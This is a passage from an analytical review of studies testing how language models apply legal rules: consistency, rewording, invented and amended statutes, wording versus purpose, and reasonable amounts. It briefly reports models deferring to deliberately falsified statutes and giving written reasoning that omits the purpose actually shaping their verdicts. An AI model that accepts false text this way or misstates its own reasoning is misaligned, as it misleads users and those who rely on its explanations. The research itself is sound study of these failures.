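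Consistency also depends on the type of task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, all now superseded. The models were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge. When they had to apply legal principles to new facts, consistency fell to between 17% and 61% on complex tasks and between 62% and 92% on simpler ones. The study counted two answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the verdict itself changed less often than these figures suggest.

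More recent models are mostly consistent on short questions with set answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions to three models 12 times each. Each question asked whether a confidentiality agreement supported, contradicted or didn't mention a given statement, such as one about the right to make copies. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on all 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24. On five questions, Gemini gave the same wrong answer every time. All three models already have successors.

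One of those successors, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was more consistent than five other models in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which had models judge customer-support conversations against written rules three times each. Its agreement with itself was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The least consistent model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 0.74. Like legal judgment, the task consists of applying a stated rule to facts, though customer support isn't law.

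### The same question in other words

Two debtors with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words. A model that answers consistently when given the same prompt repeatedly may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model used as a judge can become more stable under either repetition or rewording while becoming less stable under the other.

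When Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept the contract and the question the same but varied which other statements the model saw and how it had to list its answers, the number of questions on which Claude Sonnet 5 always gave the same answer fell from 29 to 23. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%, so a test that reported only accuracy would not have shown the drop in consistency.

The largest effects come from older models. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the insurance study that first appeared as *Not ready for the bench*. Each of its 138 invented disputes depends on how ordinary English speakers would understand a word in a policy. In one, a driver's satellite navigation unit breaks in an accident, and the policy covers car "accessories". The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some versions asked whether the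 person was covered, with the options ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the person was not covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

The researchers ran every version on 15 models, which gave 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of these combinations. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it appears, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that a person is not covered, which people also find confusing. GPT-4 accounted for five of the nine unanimous results, and it gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. But even when the researchers dropped the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

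The choice of models also limits the study. Apart from GPT-4, all were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. Three gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question. The researchers also took the verdict from the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so the models could not reason before answering. They chose these models because some judges and scholars had argued that training on huge amounts of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. The results are strong evidence against that argument, but much weaker evidence against current models that reason before they answer.

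The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested fewer disputes but many more wordings, with 2,000 machine-written versions of each of five questions. Purushothama and colleagues cite his results as evidence of considerable sensitivity to wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recalculates the figures for GPT-4.1, since superseded, and interprets them more favourably. In two of the five disputes, rewording reversed the verdict at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the time, and in another between 2% and 9%. In the other two, the answer approached a coin flip, with reversals in 28% to 52% and 31% to 47% of rewordings. All five disputes came from heavily contested litigation, so a typical question might produce fewer reversals. But a debtor whose question resembled the two least stable ones could get almost any answer by rephrasing it.

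Grimmelmann and colleagues examined one dispute over a prenuptial agreement. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the case and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing date counted as the end of the marriage under the agreement. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had reported that an OpenAI model favoured the second date by more than 100 to 1. A later version of that model favoured the first date by more than 2 to 1.

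When the critics offered the two dates as options A and B, GPT-3.5 chose A with a probability of 91% whichever date A stood for, and Claude 3 Sonnet with at least 94%. GPT-4o's answers depended less on the order but varied with the names. It immediately committed to the second date 23.5% of the time when "Jennie" had filed and "Mark" was paying, and 47.3% of the time when the names were swapped.

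A court could make such results repeatable by prescribing one model, one wording and one set of settings. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that every arbitrary choice of this kind makes it harder to justify treating the answer as the meaning of the text. They repeated another of Arbel and Hoffman's experiments, which measured how closely a model associates "flood" with natural and man-made causes, using four defensible combinations of technical settings. Each combination would have given a repeatable answer, but one result supported the court's decision, one contradicted it, one was inconclusive and one failed the experiment's own quality check.

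The order in which the parties appear still affects later models' verdicts. Suttle and Lillis gave models a written argument for each side and then swapped the parties' places. Some verdicts would have changed even without the swap, because the models' answers vary between identical calls. The middle column below estimates how often that would happen, based on the stability figures above. The estimate is a range because the rate depends on whether the variation is concentrated in a few cases or spread across all of them.

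| Model | Expected disagreement between two identical calls | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8–15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 28–40% | 58% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has an effect well beyond ordinary instability. That seems right for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and probably for GPT-5.1, but repetition alone could account for all the changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The comparison is rough because the background rate comes from prompts without arguments.

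### Proper uncertainty or a hidden coin toss

Judges had already disagreed about all 500 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions. A model that sometimes favours one party and sometimes the other may therefore reflect real doubt in the law, and the expert's finding that every analysis was sound supports this view. People's judgments also vary. According to *Generative Gap Filling*, a typical person's judgment lies 21 to 23 points from a group's average, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

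But if doubt in the law were the main cause, different models should give inconsistent answers to the same questions, and the three models in the 2025 study mostly didn't. This evidence is limited because every question was contested, so there was little variation in doubt to produce a shared pattern. A stronger objection is that models also change their answers to questions with only one correct answer, which doubt in the law can't explain. GPT-4 gave two answers about the aunt's pistol, and GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on six of 30 contract questions.

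Even when a legal question has no settled answer, it matters how a model conveys that uncertainty to the person asking. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench for deciding a hard custody case by coin toss, although either outcome may have been defensible. According to the study in National Law Review, human inconsistency tends to follow patterns, such as a judge's politics, whereas a model's is random noise. Noise at least doesn't favour one kind of litigant, but GPT-4o's responses to "Jennie" and "Mark" suggest that not all of a model's variation is noise.

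The models appeared certain partly because of how the experiments were designed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's prompts required a model to pick a winner, so it could not report that it found a case close. In the prenuptial tests, where GPT-4o could write freely, it often gave a few equivocating sentences instead of choosing a date. The 2025 results therefore show that verdicts vary when a model must pick a winner, but they do not show how often a model would present a doubtful point as settled to someone asking for advice.

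If a model gives a plain verdict, owners can't see that the question is in doubt. A careful lawyer who thought the cargo bicycle claim had a 30% chance would tell every owner that the claim is arguable but will probably fail. If 100 owners instead asked a model with 70% stability that answers only yes or no, about 70 would get the answer that the bicycle is not a motor vehicle, and the other 30 would get the answer that it is. Both groups would also receive a competent legal analysis supporting the answer they got.

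## Common rules, rare rules and invented rules

If a model answers by resemblance to its training text, it should do well on rules that forty states have adopted and badly on rare ones. Testing the model on invented rules seems the obvious way to check whether it answers this way.

### Portles and rolangs

In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues tried their statutes of made-up words on the most capable version of GPT-3 then available. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. One of the statutes has three subsections:

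- (a) A rolang is any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- (b) A soultratessly is any oxideney or any chastiles.
- (c) A parkinse is any portle or any frestes.

The prompt adds that Alexis is a portle and asks whether subsection (b) applies to her. A portle is a parkinse under (c), and a parkinse is a rolang under (a). Subsection (b) covers only oxideneys and chastiles, and nothing makes Alexis either one, so the answer is no. GPT-3 restated all three definitions and then wrote that (b) applies because Alexis is a portle.

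GPT-3 answered 78% of 1,000 such questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. When each definition covered four things instead of two, accuracy fell to 69%. About 97% of its errors with invented words were false positives, meaning it applied a provision that didn't apply. The correct answer to half of the questions was no. If that proportion held for the small statutes, GPT-3 was wrong on about 43% of the questions where the provision didn't apply. A legal adviser who made the same errors would often tell clients that they qualified for an exemption that didn't apply to them, but would seldom miss one that did.

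The experiment had no version in ordinary words, so the effect of the strange words can't be measured directly. The legal layout wasn't the problem, because accuracy over all sizes of statute was 73% whether the definitions were written as numbered subsections or as plain sentences. Worked examples made a much larger difference. After seeing two solved questions about another subsection of the same statute, GPT-3 got all 1,000 questions on the smallest statutes right. The words were just as strange as before, so their strangeness can't have caused the errors it made without examples.

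GPT-3 may have misunderstood what it means for a subsection to "apply". The wording of the question strongly affected accuracy. When the researchers asked whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" subsection (b), accuracy was 52%. Alexis is a rolang, but for a different reason, which probably made the model more likely to answer yes. Even with two solved examples, GPT-3 reached only 81% on statutes three wide and three deep, which are still much simpler than many sections of the United States Code.

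### The law of a fictional country

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, gave later models a more realistic version of the task. Their benchmark, CL-bench, contains 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts invented some of the material, such as a complete legal system for a fictional country, with precedents. They made other sets by altering real documents or by drawing on obscure and very recent sources. A model without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

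With the documents in the prompt, ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. Every model did much better on the tasks that involved legal and regulatory rules, solving more than 29% of them, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and the main rival models in the test also have successors.

These figures look worse than GPT-3's, but the marking is far stricter. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on an expert's checklist. The checklist has about 15 items for a typical task on a new rule system and can include formatting requirements. A model that met each of 15 requirements 94% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 40% of the tasks (0.94^15 ≈ 0.40). GPT-5.1 may therefore have applied most of the individual rules correctly.

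Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the documents and 62% misapplied something, with many doing both. Weaker models ignored the documents more often, in up to 66% of their failures, but the share of failures with a misapplied rule was between 60% and 66% for every model. Better models seem to miss less of the prompt, but when they fail, they misapply rules about as often as weaker models do.

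Models also did much better when the rules resembled a reference manual with explicit provisions than when the task was to advise on a dispute. Advising required them to identify the parties, weigh evidence and reason from principles. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for Qwen 3 Max.

Like the rolang experiment, CL-bench doesn't pair its new rules with familiar ones of similar difficulty. Both show that models make mistakes with new rules, but not that the newness causes the mistakes.

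### The ranking of majority, minority and hypothetical rules

*Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember* makes the missing comparison. Colin Doyle, of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Aaron Tucker, of the research organisation FAR.AI, told models to answer an exam question as a legal expert, and varied only the rule.

The outcome of a case can depend on which rule applies. For example, a hairdresser might promise not to work at any other salon in the same street for three months after leaving a job. Most states enforce reasonable non-compete agreements like this one, so the promise would probably be binding. California refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements, so the promise wouldn't be binding there. Under a made-up rule, it might be binding only if the hairdresser signed it in front of a notary. The facts of the case would then need to mention a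 notary, although that detail isn't decisive under either real rule.

Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. Different ways of answering lead to different predictions:

| How a model answers | Expected result |
|---|---|
| It applies whatever rule the prompt states | Equal scores on all three kinds |
| It does better the more text it has seen about a rule | Majority first, minority second, hypothetical last |
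| It sometimes falls back on the majority rule | Majority first, with lower scores wherever another rule conflicts with it |

If familiarity alone determined the ranking, hypothetical rules would come last, because no state's statutes or court opinions apply them. They don't come last, which suggests interference, in which a better-known rule pulls the answer away from the rule in the prompt.

But hypothetical rules also differ from the majority rule, so it isn't obvious why accuracy should fall less on them than on minority rules. This may be because they more often lead to the same result as the majority rule. Suppose a model falls back on the majority rule in 20% of cases and otherwise makes no mistakes. It scores 100% on majority rules, and 80% on minority rules if these always lead to the opposite result. If a hypothetical rule agrees with the majority rule on half of the facts, the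 model scores 90% on it, because it still gets the right answer half the time it falls back on the majority rule.

Doyle and Tucker wrote their facts so that each rule would change the outcome, which limits such accidents. In a dispute over damages, three rules can produce three different amounts. This is harder with hearsay, the doctrine that restricts second-hand statements as evidence. If the only question is whether a court may hear a statement, at least two of any three rules must give the same answer.

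Another possible reason is that legal writers often discuss a minority rule next to the majority rule it rejects. A model may therefore associate the minority rule's wording with the majority rule's outcome, while a rule about notaries has no such associations.

Chess offers a parallel where a computer can mark every answer. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, on a variant in which each capture also blows up the neighbouring pieces. The researchers picked 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a serious blunder in atomic chess. On these positions, the models' moves reduced their chance of winning by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning reduced the gap. The effect is probably smaller in an average position, since the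 researchers chose positions where habits from ordinary chess would do the most damage. Weaker general skill at atomic chess could also explain part of the gap.

### From the ranking to "remembering, not reasoning"

Doyle and Tucker's own conclusions are cautious. They write that performance on legal tasks "may be grounded in" similarity to training data. A reader could easily turn this into the stronger claim that models remember the law and don't reason about it. That claim needs the following argument:

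1. The number of states that follow a rule indicates how much training text there is about it.
2. The three kinds of rule are equally hard to apply to the chosen facts.
3. A model that reasoned from the stated rule would therefore do equally well on all three.
4. The models did not do equally well.
5. So they answered from memory.

The number of states that follow a rule is only a loose guide to how often it appears in training text. California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements, for example, may be better known than many majority rules. A hypothetical rule may be familiar too, if a state once followed it or another country still does. Doyle and Tucker also point out that law schools test students with hypothetical rules, so training text may include many exam answers that apply a made-up rule exactly as stated. If so, models could do better on hypothetical rules than on minority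 rules without any interference, because they have seen more examples of the exercise.

The rules may also differ in difficulty, even when the facts stay the same. A rule that voids every non-compete agreement takes one step to apply, while a rule that enforces reasonable ones requires a judgment about time, place and the employer's interests. The minority rule is easier in this pair, so a lower score on it would be especially good evidence of interference. In other pairs, the minority rule might have an extra exception that explains a lower score.

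Replacing the legal terms in all three rules with invented words, as in the rolang statutes, would help settle this. The number of steps would stay the same, but the associations with real law would mostly disappear. If models then did as well on minority rules as on majority ones, memory would be the likely cause of the original gap. If they still did worse on minority rules, those rules are probably harder to apply.

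The weakest premise is that a reasoner would do equally well on common, rare and invented rules. A lawyer who has practised for twenty years under one state's rule will make more mistakes after moving to a state with the opposite rule, but that doesn't mean the lawyer can't reason. Unequal scores show that a model doesn't apply rules perfectly, but it may still apply them most of the time.

A model relying purely on memory would ignore the prompt and always give the majority rule's outcome, so it would score zero on cases where the minority rule requires the opposite. A model that only applied the stated rule would score no worse when the rule changed. The ranking places models somewhere between the two, but only the size of the gaps could show how close they are to either. Nunes and colleagues found that models' use of rules carries over to newly written cases, which also counts against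 the pure-memory account.

There is better support for the more modest claim that familiarity inflates scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used GPT-4o to reword questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, so that they described key terms instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models on the law questions fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. Law was among the subjects with the most questions already on the web, and it had one of the largest drops. Some of the drop may come from the extra step of working out what each description refers to, rather than from lost familiarity.

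### When the law changes

After an amendment, a model can confuse two versions of a rule, such as the old and new limits on the bankruptcy exemption for a car. It can apply the old figure to a new case or the new figure to an old one.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, call these errors post-cutoff staleness and recency bias. They tested for both with 312 questions on German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, and experts checked them. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a handwritten signature on January 1 of that year. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful at the time, although police have been able to order such tests themselves since August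 2017.

Without outside help, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both since superseded, did very badly on amendments made after their training data ended. This is weak evidence of interference, because a model can't apply a rule it has never seen. When the researchers used software to find the version of the law in force on the date of the facts and put it in the prompt, performance improved substantially on all types of question, including those governed by an older version. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the models tested on the older law, could therefore often set aside a newer rule when the prompt contained the right text. Ordinary web search helped less reliably, and models using it often applied current law to old facts.

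Other studies report that models favor old rules over new ones. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a study of Taiwanese law, reports that leading models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data when tested on *LawShift*, a benchmark of amended statutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2, since superseded, was right in all 20 cases on the settled rules for forming a contract, but in only seven of ten on a 2018 amendment and related developments. The study suggests "precedent overfitting", meaning that older case law has too much influence on the answer. The amendment was years old, so its recency is unlikely to explain the errors. But ten cases is a small sample, and they may have been harder than the ones on contract formation.

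Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found the opposite pattern with Korean law in *CALRK-Bench*. They gave models a summary of a court's decision and a description of a change in the law, and asked them to choose, from four options, when the conduct and the trial could have taken place for a court to reach a similar result. The correct answer depended on the earlier law in some questions and on the later law in others.

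| Model and reasoning setting | Correct when the earlier law governs | Correct when the later law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 62.0% |

Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing would give 25%, so scores of 0% and 5.3% mean that the models consistently chose wrong options. A habit of assuming that the later law applies would have this effect. But Jung and colleagues point out that the questions governed by the earlier law are more complicated, because they can require a model to consider the date of the conduct and the date of the trial together. A model that considered only the trial date could repeatedly make the same error without any influence from memory.

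The large gains from extra reasoning suggest that complexity explains much of the gap. But GPT-5 stopped improving on the earlier-law questions at medium effort and still did 27 points worse on them at high effort. Of the 100 questions, 92 concern laws that a court struck down as unconstitutional or precedents that a court changed, and only eight concern amended statutes.

Interference could explain any result unless someone measures beforehand how well a model knows each version of a rule. If models favour the old rule in India and the new one in Korea, a supporter of the interference explanation can say that the models knew the favoured rule better in each case.

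*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) avoided part of this problem by giving models one version of the text at a time. It matched Thai court decisions with the statutes in force at the time and with the current versions of the same sections. This matters because about half of the 156,650 decisions it examined cite law that has since changed.

In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. An amendment added them in 2015. A model reached the same result as the court when given the older text, but decided in the sister's favor when given the current text.

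Across 13 open-weight models, average scores were 0.45 points lower out of 10 with the current text than with the old one when the amendment had changed the rule, and no lower when it had changed only the wording. On average, the models responded to changes in the law and not to changes in phrasing, as models that apply rules should. The drop is small, but many amendments would not have reversed the outcome of the particular case. The test was also easy because most models had little old knowledge that could interfere. Only five open-weight models could recall any Thai law when Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked them to work from memory.

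### When the text in the prompt wins

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that a false statute can strongly influence a model that knows the real one, which is surprising if memory sometimes overrides a stated rule. The study used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one act repeals another or extends its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the true texts, and then with texts that the researchers had altered to mislead them, for instance by changing an effective date or the terms of an exception. The instructions allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading.

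| Model | From memory | With true texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced, answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory but only 14.0% when given the altered texts. The false texts must have displaced correct answers on more than half of all the questions.

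The scores only partly support Molfetta and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more easily misled. With altered texts, the larger Qwen model scored slightly higher than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same. But the larger model in each pair started with more correct answers, so it lost more of them.

Whether this deference is a fault depends on what the user wants. Doyle and Tucker's exam question requires a model to accept a hypothetical rule and work out its consequences, and a model that accepts an altered effective date is doing the same thing. A law student who stipulates a rule wants the model to follow it, but a debtor who has unknowingly copied an outdated statute would want the model to object. The EU experiment counts following the text as a failure, so a model could do badly because it is good at applying the rule it is given.

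Models follow the supplied text here but seem to follow the better-known rule in the state-law experiment, perhaps because their memory of the two subjects differs in strength. The effect of one EU act on another is an obscure subject, while the majority rule on hearsay appears in many textbooks and court opinions. The form of the text may matter too. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models can favor memory over supplied text when the prompt contains cues related to that memory, and that they rely more on supplied text when it is coherent and convincing. A minority rule shares most of its vocabulary with the majority rule and so contains many such cues, which would help explain why models do worse on it than on a hypothetical rule.

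Jung and colleagues also found signs that models rely on memory when a prompt contains only some of the relevant law. Models had to determine whether the provisions in the prompt were enough to answer a question and, if not, which other provision was needed. When provisions were missing, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71.7% with minimal reasoning to 65.1% with slightly more. The researchers suspect that the model filled the gaps from memory when it reasoned longer, and so didn't detect that anything was missing.

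Either tendency could mislead someone who asks about a car in bankruptcy. If a debtor copies paragraph (d)(2) into the prompt, a model that follows the text will use the outdated printed limit of $2,400. A model that relies on memory may correct it to $5,025, or replace it with $4,450 because that figure was in force when most of its training text was written.

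## New facts on which a rule's wording and purpose disagree

The notice "Dogs are forbidden" in the restaurant example was meant to stop pets from disturbing customers. Its wording covers the disabled man's well-behaved service dog, but keeping the dog out wouldn't help the other customers. Reading the notice again won't settle whether the man broke the rule, because whoever wrote it probably never thought of him. A model that has only learned to match words will treat this dog like any other. Lawyers disagree about whether that would be a fault.

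### Four guests and one notice

To separate the influence of wording from that of purpose, researchers vary the two independently. Nunes and colleagues did this in their experiments on old and newly written cases, with four everyday rules about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. The prompt states each rule's purpose, and each rule comes with four cases. These are the new ones for the restaurant:

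| Guest | Does the wording forbid it? | Does it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a noisy pet dog | yes | yes |
| A man with a well-behaved service dog | yes | no |
| A woman with a squawking pet parrot | no | yes |
| A man with a friend and no animal | no | no |

Participants rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the guest broke the rule. Suppose someone rates the four guests 7, 5, 3 and 1. The average is 6 when the wording forbids the conduct and 2 when it doesn't, so the wording has an effect of 4 points. The average is 5 when the conduct defeats the purpose and 3 when it doesn't, so the purpose has an effect of 2 points. The purpose would have an effect of zero for someone who looked only at the wording.

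The vehicle exemption in bankruptcy, which is meant to protect basic travel, produces the same four combinations. A commuter's car fits both the wording and the purpose, and a sofa fits neither. A car the debtor drives only for fun fits the wording but not the purpose. A pedal bicycle that is the debtor's only way to get to work fits the purpose but not the wording, because it has no motor.

### Published cases and newly written ones

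In the first of five experiments, 115 people each rated 16 cases, either from the published set or from the matching new set. Nunes and colleagues also ran four models 240 times each: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. All four have long been superseded, and all were trained before the new cases went online.

A rule's wording and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, in the old cases and the new ones. The wording changed people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old cases and 2.8 in the new ones. This surprised the researchers, who had written the new cases to match the old ones and had predicted no difference. All four models showed the same shift. The wording changed their ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old cases and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones, while purpose had a larger effect in the new cases.

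The models can't have produced this shift by remembering ratings of the new cases, because nobody had published any. Nunes and colleagues treat the shared shift as a sign that the models picked up a difference too subtle for the people who wrote the cases to notice. The evidence is suggestive, but the shift among people was only 0.3 points, and chance alone would produce one that large in about 4% of such experiments. The shift may also have an ordinary cause, such as the new wording, since a "squawking" parrot in a restaurant is a more vivid disturbance than the "naughty" monkey in the old version.

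Other results of the same experiment are evidence that the models treated familiar and unfamiliar cases differently. Every model's overall tendency to find a violation changed with whether the case was old or new, apart from any effect of wording or purpose, while people showed no detectable change of that kind. Part of this contrast is statistical. The test could detect far smaller shifts in a model, because most of the models supplied 3,840 ratings each with little spread, while the people supplied about 1,840 with much more. But Nunes and colleagues also describe the change in the weight of wording as small for people and large for models, which sample size doesn't explain.

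The models' answers also varied less than people's, even though the researchers had set each model's temperature to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. The typical standard deviation within a case was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3, compared with 1.16 for people. It was about 0.7 for the other two models, which was not a statistically significant difference from people. I would expect some gap whatever the models had learned, because 240 runs of one model are more like one person answering 240 times than like 240 people.

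A second experiment tested whether these results depended on the phrasing of the instructions. It used four smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3), most of which have since been replaced by newer releases. The researchers tried four sets of instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". These changes affected the ratings somewhat, but the rule's wording and purpose mattered in every version. The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher, with a median of 0.91. The new cases were online by then, so this experiment shows only that the results are robust to such changes.

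### A reminder to hurry

Flanagan and colleagues found in 2023 that people give more weight to a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more weight to its wording when they must wait 15 seconds before answering. Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to the models' prompts. The reminders couldn't change how long a model worked, because it produced a single number either way. The researchers reasoned that a model that understands rules should ignore the reminders, while a model repeating published results should copy the human pattern.

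Reminders to hurry or wait had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. In cases that broke only the rule's wording, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a violation 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% when told to wait, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 89% to 98%. People also find more violations in these cases when told to wait. In cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, Claude found fewer violations when told to hurry (18%, against 24% when told to wait), while people find more.

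In a further experiment, all four smaller models reacted to the reminders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, and Nunes and colleagues concede that this raises a concern about memorisation. Unlike people, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the longer wait. These reactions often disappeared when the instructions changed, unlike the effects of wording and purpose.

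The test can't separate memory from understanding as cleanly as the researchers hoped, because some instructions told the model it was a participant in a psychological study. A model that understood both the rule and the instruction might reasonably answer as a hurried participant would.

The last experiment dropped the reminders and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change between low, medium and high effort. With more effort, the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations, and the effect of wording on Claude Sonnet 5's answers fell from about 79 percentage points to 69. The developers of all five now have newer models. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without working through steps. That may be true for a one-sentence notice whose purpose is in the prompt, but not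 for the Korean questions about changes in the law, where more reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal.

### What agreement with people can show

A model's ratings could correlate at 0.9 with people's even if the model ignored purpose altogether. The imaginary person rated the four guests 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a program that reads only the wording would rate them 7, 7, 1 and 1. These ratings correlate at 0.89, mostly because they match on the two clear cases. The better evidence from Nunes and colleagues that models consider purpose is its separate effect, which they found in all 13 models.

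Even that effect is limited evidence, because the prompt told the models what each rule was for. In the snowmobile case, Judge Bucki had to work out the exemption's purpose before applying it. Real statutes often have several purposes, and the parties usually argue about which one counts. An experiment that supplies the purpose doesn't test whether models can identify it, much as a prompt that supplies the rule doesn't test whether they can find it.

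In a small sample of the models' written reasoning, Nunes and colleagues found that it tended to rest on the rule's wording, even when a case defeated only the purpose, and that it seldom mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected the verdicts, so the written reasoning could mislead a reader who relied on it to learn what had influenced them.

Grimmelmann and colleagues object more broadly that fluent legal text from a model is a facade, because a legitimate interpretation has to work forward from the legal materials to a conclusion. Their objection concerns whether a court may rely on the output, and a model could respond reliably to wording and purpose and still be unsuitable for that use. Nunes and colleagues themselves hold that agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. On four simple rules, the models mostly responded to the differences that mattered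 but only partly ignored those that didn't. This is good evidence against rote recall, though Doyle and Tucker's results on rarely adopted rules suggest that familiarity still matters when the rule is new.

### Reasonable amounts

Lawmakers can avoid some conflicts between wording and purpose by writing a standard instead of a rule. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes its conditions in advance. A standard leaves the judgment for later, usually with the word "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for amounts in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the others gave an ideal one. The models, released in 2024 and 2025 and now largely superseded, answered each question 20 times, giving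 a reasonable amount as a number without any reasoning.

Patel and colleagues judge that the models matched people fairly well, since the models' typical answers mostly fell within the human range. But the distributions of model and human answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the differences were large.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
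| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution pollutes again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of a non-compete restriction | 6 months | 12 months |

The researchers see a possible lean towards government and corporations, but say they did not design the questions to detect one. Some answers may reflect existing law. For example, federal immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a deportation order, which is exactly the models' median answer. But recalling legal figures wouldn't explain the low spending on car safety.

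On the landlord question, the models almost always answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as a fixed rule. But California's landlord law presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, so this answer too may come from a statute. The question also contained no facts that could justify a different number. To test whether a model treats the standard as a rule, a tester would have to add such facts, like a burst pipe or a tenant who works nights, and check whether the answer changes.

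The models also answered a little more like men, white people, older people and graduates than like others. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.702 with men and 0.695 with women. The widest gap was between people with a bachelor's degree (0.706) and people without one (0.687).

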